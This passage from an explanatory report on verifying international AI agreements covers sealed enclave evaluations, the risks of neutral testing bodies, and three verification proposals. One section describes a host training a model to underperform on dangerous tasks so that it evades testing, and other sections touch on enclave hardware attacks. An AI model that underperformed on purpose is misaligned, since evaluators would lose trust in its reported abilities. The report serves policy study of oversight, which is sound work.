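5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

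The fourth step is a form of managed access, because each side can hide part of its code if it proves that the hidden part is harmless.

AVERI, an American non-profit that studies how to audit AI, used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI's questions came from a reserve never shown to any model and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers.

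The trial showed that a company and an outside tester could both protect real secrets during a test. It was much easier than a test between rivals would be, because the participants wanted it to succeed and Google was risking only a small model that it had already released. Google also could not rewrite all of its proprietary code in a form that the checking program could approve, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted. The trial relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint, so the company being tested helped to vouch for the test.

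The model's answers did leave the enclave, because AVERI's staff had to read and mark them. A rival's testers would therefore learn a lot about how well the model reasons. If Google could not see the questions, it could not tell whether a tester was looking for dangers or collecting examples to train a competing model. Rivals could reduce this risk by limiting the length of the test or by having an approved program inside the enclave mark the answers. Automatic marking would make it harder for experts to notice when a plausible recipe for a pathogen would fail or an odd-looking one would work.

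The largest models would also be harder to protect. The 2024 trial used a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it. Every connection between the chips would then need protection too, and the report on the trial warned that the timing of traffic between them could leak information about the model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching separate secure devices to AI chips. These would reveal only the final result of an evaluation and could show that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. CAISI, a US government body, has signed an agreement with OpenMined to study confidential evaluations but has no comparable arrangement with a Chinese institution.

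### Can each side trust the machine and the model?

An enclave protects both sides only if the chip's secret key stays secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker can use software alone to extract a root secret from one older generation of AMD server processors. The attack does not apply directly to the Google trial, which used Intel and Nvidia chips, but it shows why a government might hesitate to put its country's best model in an enclave.

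Whoever owns the building could also let a spy agency attach probes to the chips. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that enclave designers need to account for physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks.

The nationality of the manufacturers matters as well. An enclave is secure only if the chip maker and the company renting out the computer do not conspire against the user. In the Google trial all these companies were American, and Beijing would worry that Washington could order them to cooperate in secret. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese chips. The two governments could buy a batch of machines and take some apart at random, as with the warhead detectors, but checking a chip with billions of transistors is far harder than checking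 a simple radiation counter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests building small clusters of computers that both sides can guard. Guarding them could keep out people with probes, but it would not reveal a flaw that a manufacturer had built into the chip.

The testers' main doubt is whether they have been given the right model. If the company later releases a model, they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model they tested. But a fingerprint changes completely if even one weight changes, and Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

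If a model will never be released, inspectors have no released version to compare it with. Instead, the host could register the fingerprint of each large model when it finishes training, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that it produces the registered weights. This would prove where the tested model came from, but to rule out a better model in another building, inspectors would also need an account of how the host had used all its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart add that intelligence agencies might notice a far more capable model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, but could easily miss one used only for hacking or AI research.

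A host could also present the right model after training it to do badly on dangerous tasks. An enclave makes this harder because the host cannot prepare the model for questions the host has never seen, but the host could still train it to do badly on biology in general. To detect this, the testers might need to fine-tune the model, and the two sides would then have to agree on what extra training to allow in the enclave.

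### A neutral tester

Two rivals could both admit an outside body that would tell each of them only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman write that in principle this would eliminate the trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, both states have to trust the outsider to be able and willing to do its job. A state that suspects bias will fear that the outsider would keep quiet about its rival's violations.

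UNSCOM is a warning that a rival may also penetrate the neutral body. Helene Boatner spent 30 years in US intelligence and then worked with the American mission to the UN. In *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations*, written at the end of the 1990s, she advises governments to assume that anything they give such a body may soon reach all its members. She adds that nationality is a poor guide to an employee's loyalty, so excluding Americans and Chinese from its staff would not solve the problem.

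The neutral body would have to employ its own testers permanently, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors. This would be expensive because AI companies compete for the same people, and some testers would eventually leave to work for them. The body would also have to buy and maintain its own equipment. UNSCOM accepted a free camera network from the United States, and the hidden antennas reportedly came with it. An UNSCOM with its own staff and engineers would have been much harder to exploit, but it would also have found less without national laboratories, U-2 flights and foreign code-breakers.

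Raw data would be the most dangerous thing for the body to keep, because an archive of the models' answers would be an obvious target for both countries' spies. It would be safer to let the enclave mark the test, release only the kind of result both sides had agreed to share, and destroy everything else. Nobody could then go back to the answers, so the two sides would have to agree to repeat the test if they disputed the result.

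A group of governments already tests AI models together. The international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, carried out its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights the company had published, on its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages. In another exercise, reported in July 2025, members tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking skills. These exercises gave the institutes practice in running the same test in the same way, which is difficult because small differences in settings can change a score.

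The exercises did little to test whether rivals could trust such a body, because China was not among the network's founding members and testing a model with published weights puts no secret at risk. A body that both countries accepted would probably need a host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both and whose institute has now tested a company's model without seeing the weights.

### Sharing the equipment and the results

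Members of the Open Skies Treaty inspected one another's cameras and received copies of the same pictures, so they did not need a neutral body. Rivals testing AI could likewise inspect the test computer together, approve its software and receive the same result at the same time. UNSCOM's engineers would have had a good chance of finding an extra antenna if they had examined the American relay towers as thoroughly as Russian inspectors examined an American aircraft. A signed fingerprint of the cameras' software would not have revealed the antenna, which was not part of that software.

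A shared result would also be harder to misrepresent. CAISI and DeepSeek can publish different accounts of V4 because each ran its own tests. If both had signed the same test beforehand, they could dispute only how to interpret the scores.

Open Skies went further and let every member buy the pictures. Sharing an AI's answers that widely would be reckless in a test of biological skills, because they might include workable instructions for making a pathogen. The governments could instead share the verdict with every member and keep the answers sealed.

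The governments would also have to decide in advance what happens to the data when one of them leaves, which the Open Skies Treaty left unclear. An AI agreement could require the data to stay encrypted under a key split between the two sides. A government that left could then destroy its part, and nobody could read the data again unless someone had already made a readable copy. The other side would still know the verdicts, so each government should assume that the other will keep anything it learns from a test.

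### Three proposals for checking an AI agreement

Several groups of researchers have combined methods like these into plans for verifying an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs in November 2024, and Mauricio Baker and four co-authors followed in 2025 with *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

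| Proposal | What it would check | What is ready | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are, whether they are training a very large model, and whether evaluations are genuine | Inspectors could start at once; most technical methods need years of research | Little with enclaves, much more if inspectors see code |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Rules on the models, data and code of projects using thousands of chips for months | Interviews and whistleblower schemes; devices on or near the chips need more research | Little, if the devices work as planned |
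| Scher and colleagues | A ban on training above a set amount of computing, and on research towards superintelligence | Most of it, relying on inspectors with physical access to chips | A good deal, which the draft accepts as a cost |

Scher and Thiergart, who deal most directly with testing, estimated that a reliable way to prove two models are the same was one to four years off. Less than two years later, the Google trial brought it closer for small models and friendly participants, but not for the hostile governments they had in mind. Even a perfectly sealed test can fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and Scher and Thiergart thought improving on this would take much longer than solving the security problems.

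Baker and his co-authors put more emphasis on secrecy. Three of their six methods depend on people, including whistleblowers, and the other three on machines. One machine method uses security features inside AI chips, another taps the data passing between chips, and the third uses sensors to compare the chips' electricity use with what the host has declared. The machines would protect secrets best because they would analyse the data and report only violations. But the co-authors expect that a determined government could evade the machines until researchers make much more progress.

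The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is the easiest to put into effect, because it depends least on unproven devices. It would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. No one could keep more than about 16 advanced AI chips outside a monitored building. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead, but they accept both because they believe superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

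The draft treaty protects secrets much less carefully than the experience in Iraq suggests it should. It would support American and Chinese efforts to gather their own information. Its inspectors would also have to see companies' training methods to check that permitted training used only approved ones. A halt in AI development would make some of these secrets less valuable, since a company could not use a rival's best training method to build a more powerful model. But if the treaty collapsed, each side would keep what it had learned and could use it in the race that followed.

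Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres away from military bases and from other sensitive computers, a partial remedy that needs no new technology. Iraq could not easily have separated its secrets this way, but AI companies still can for data centres they have not yet started building. Separate buildings would not protect the secrets in the model itself.
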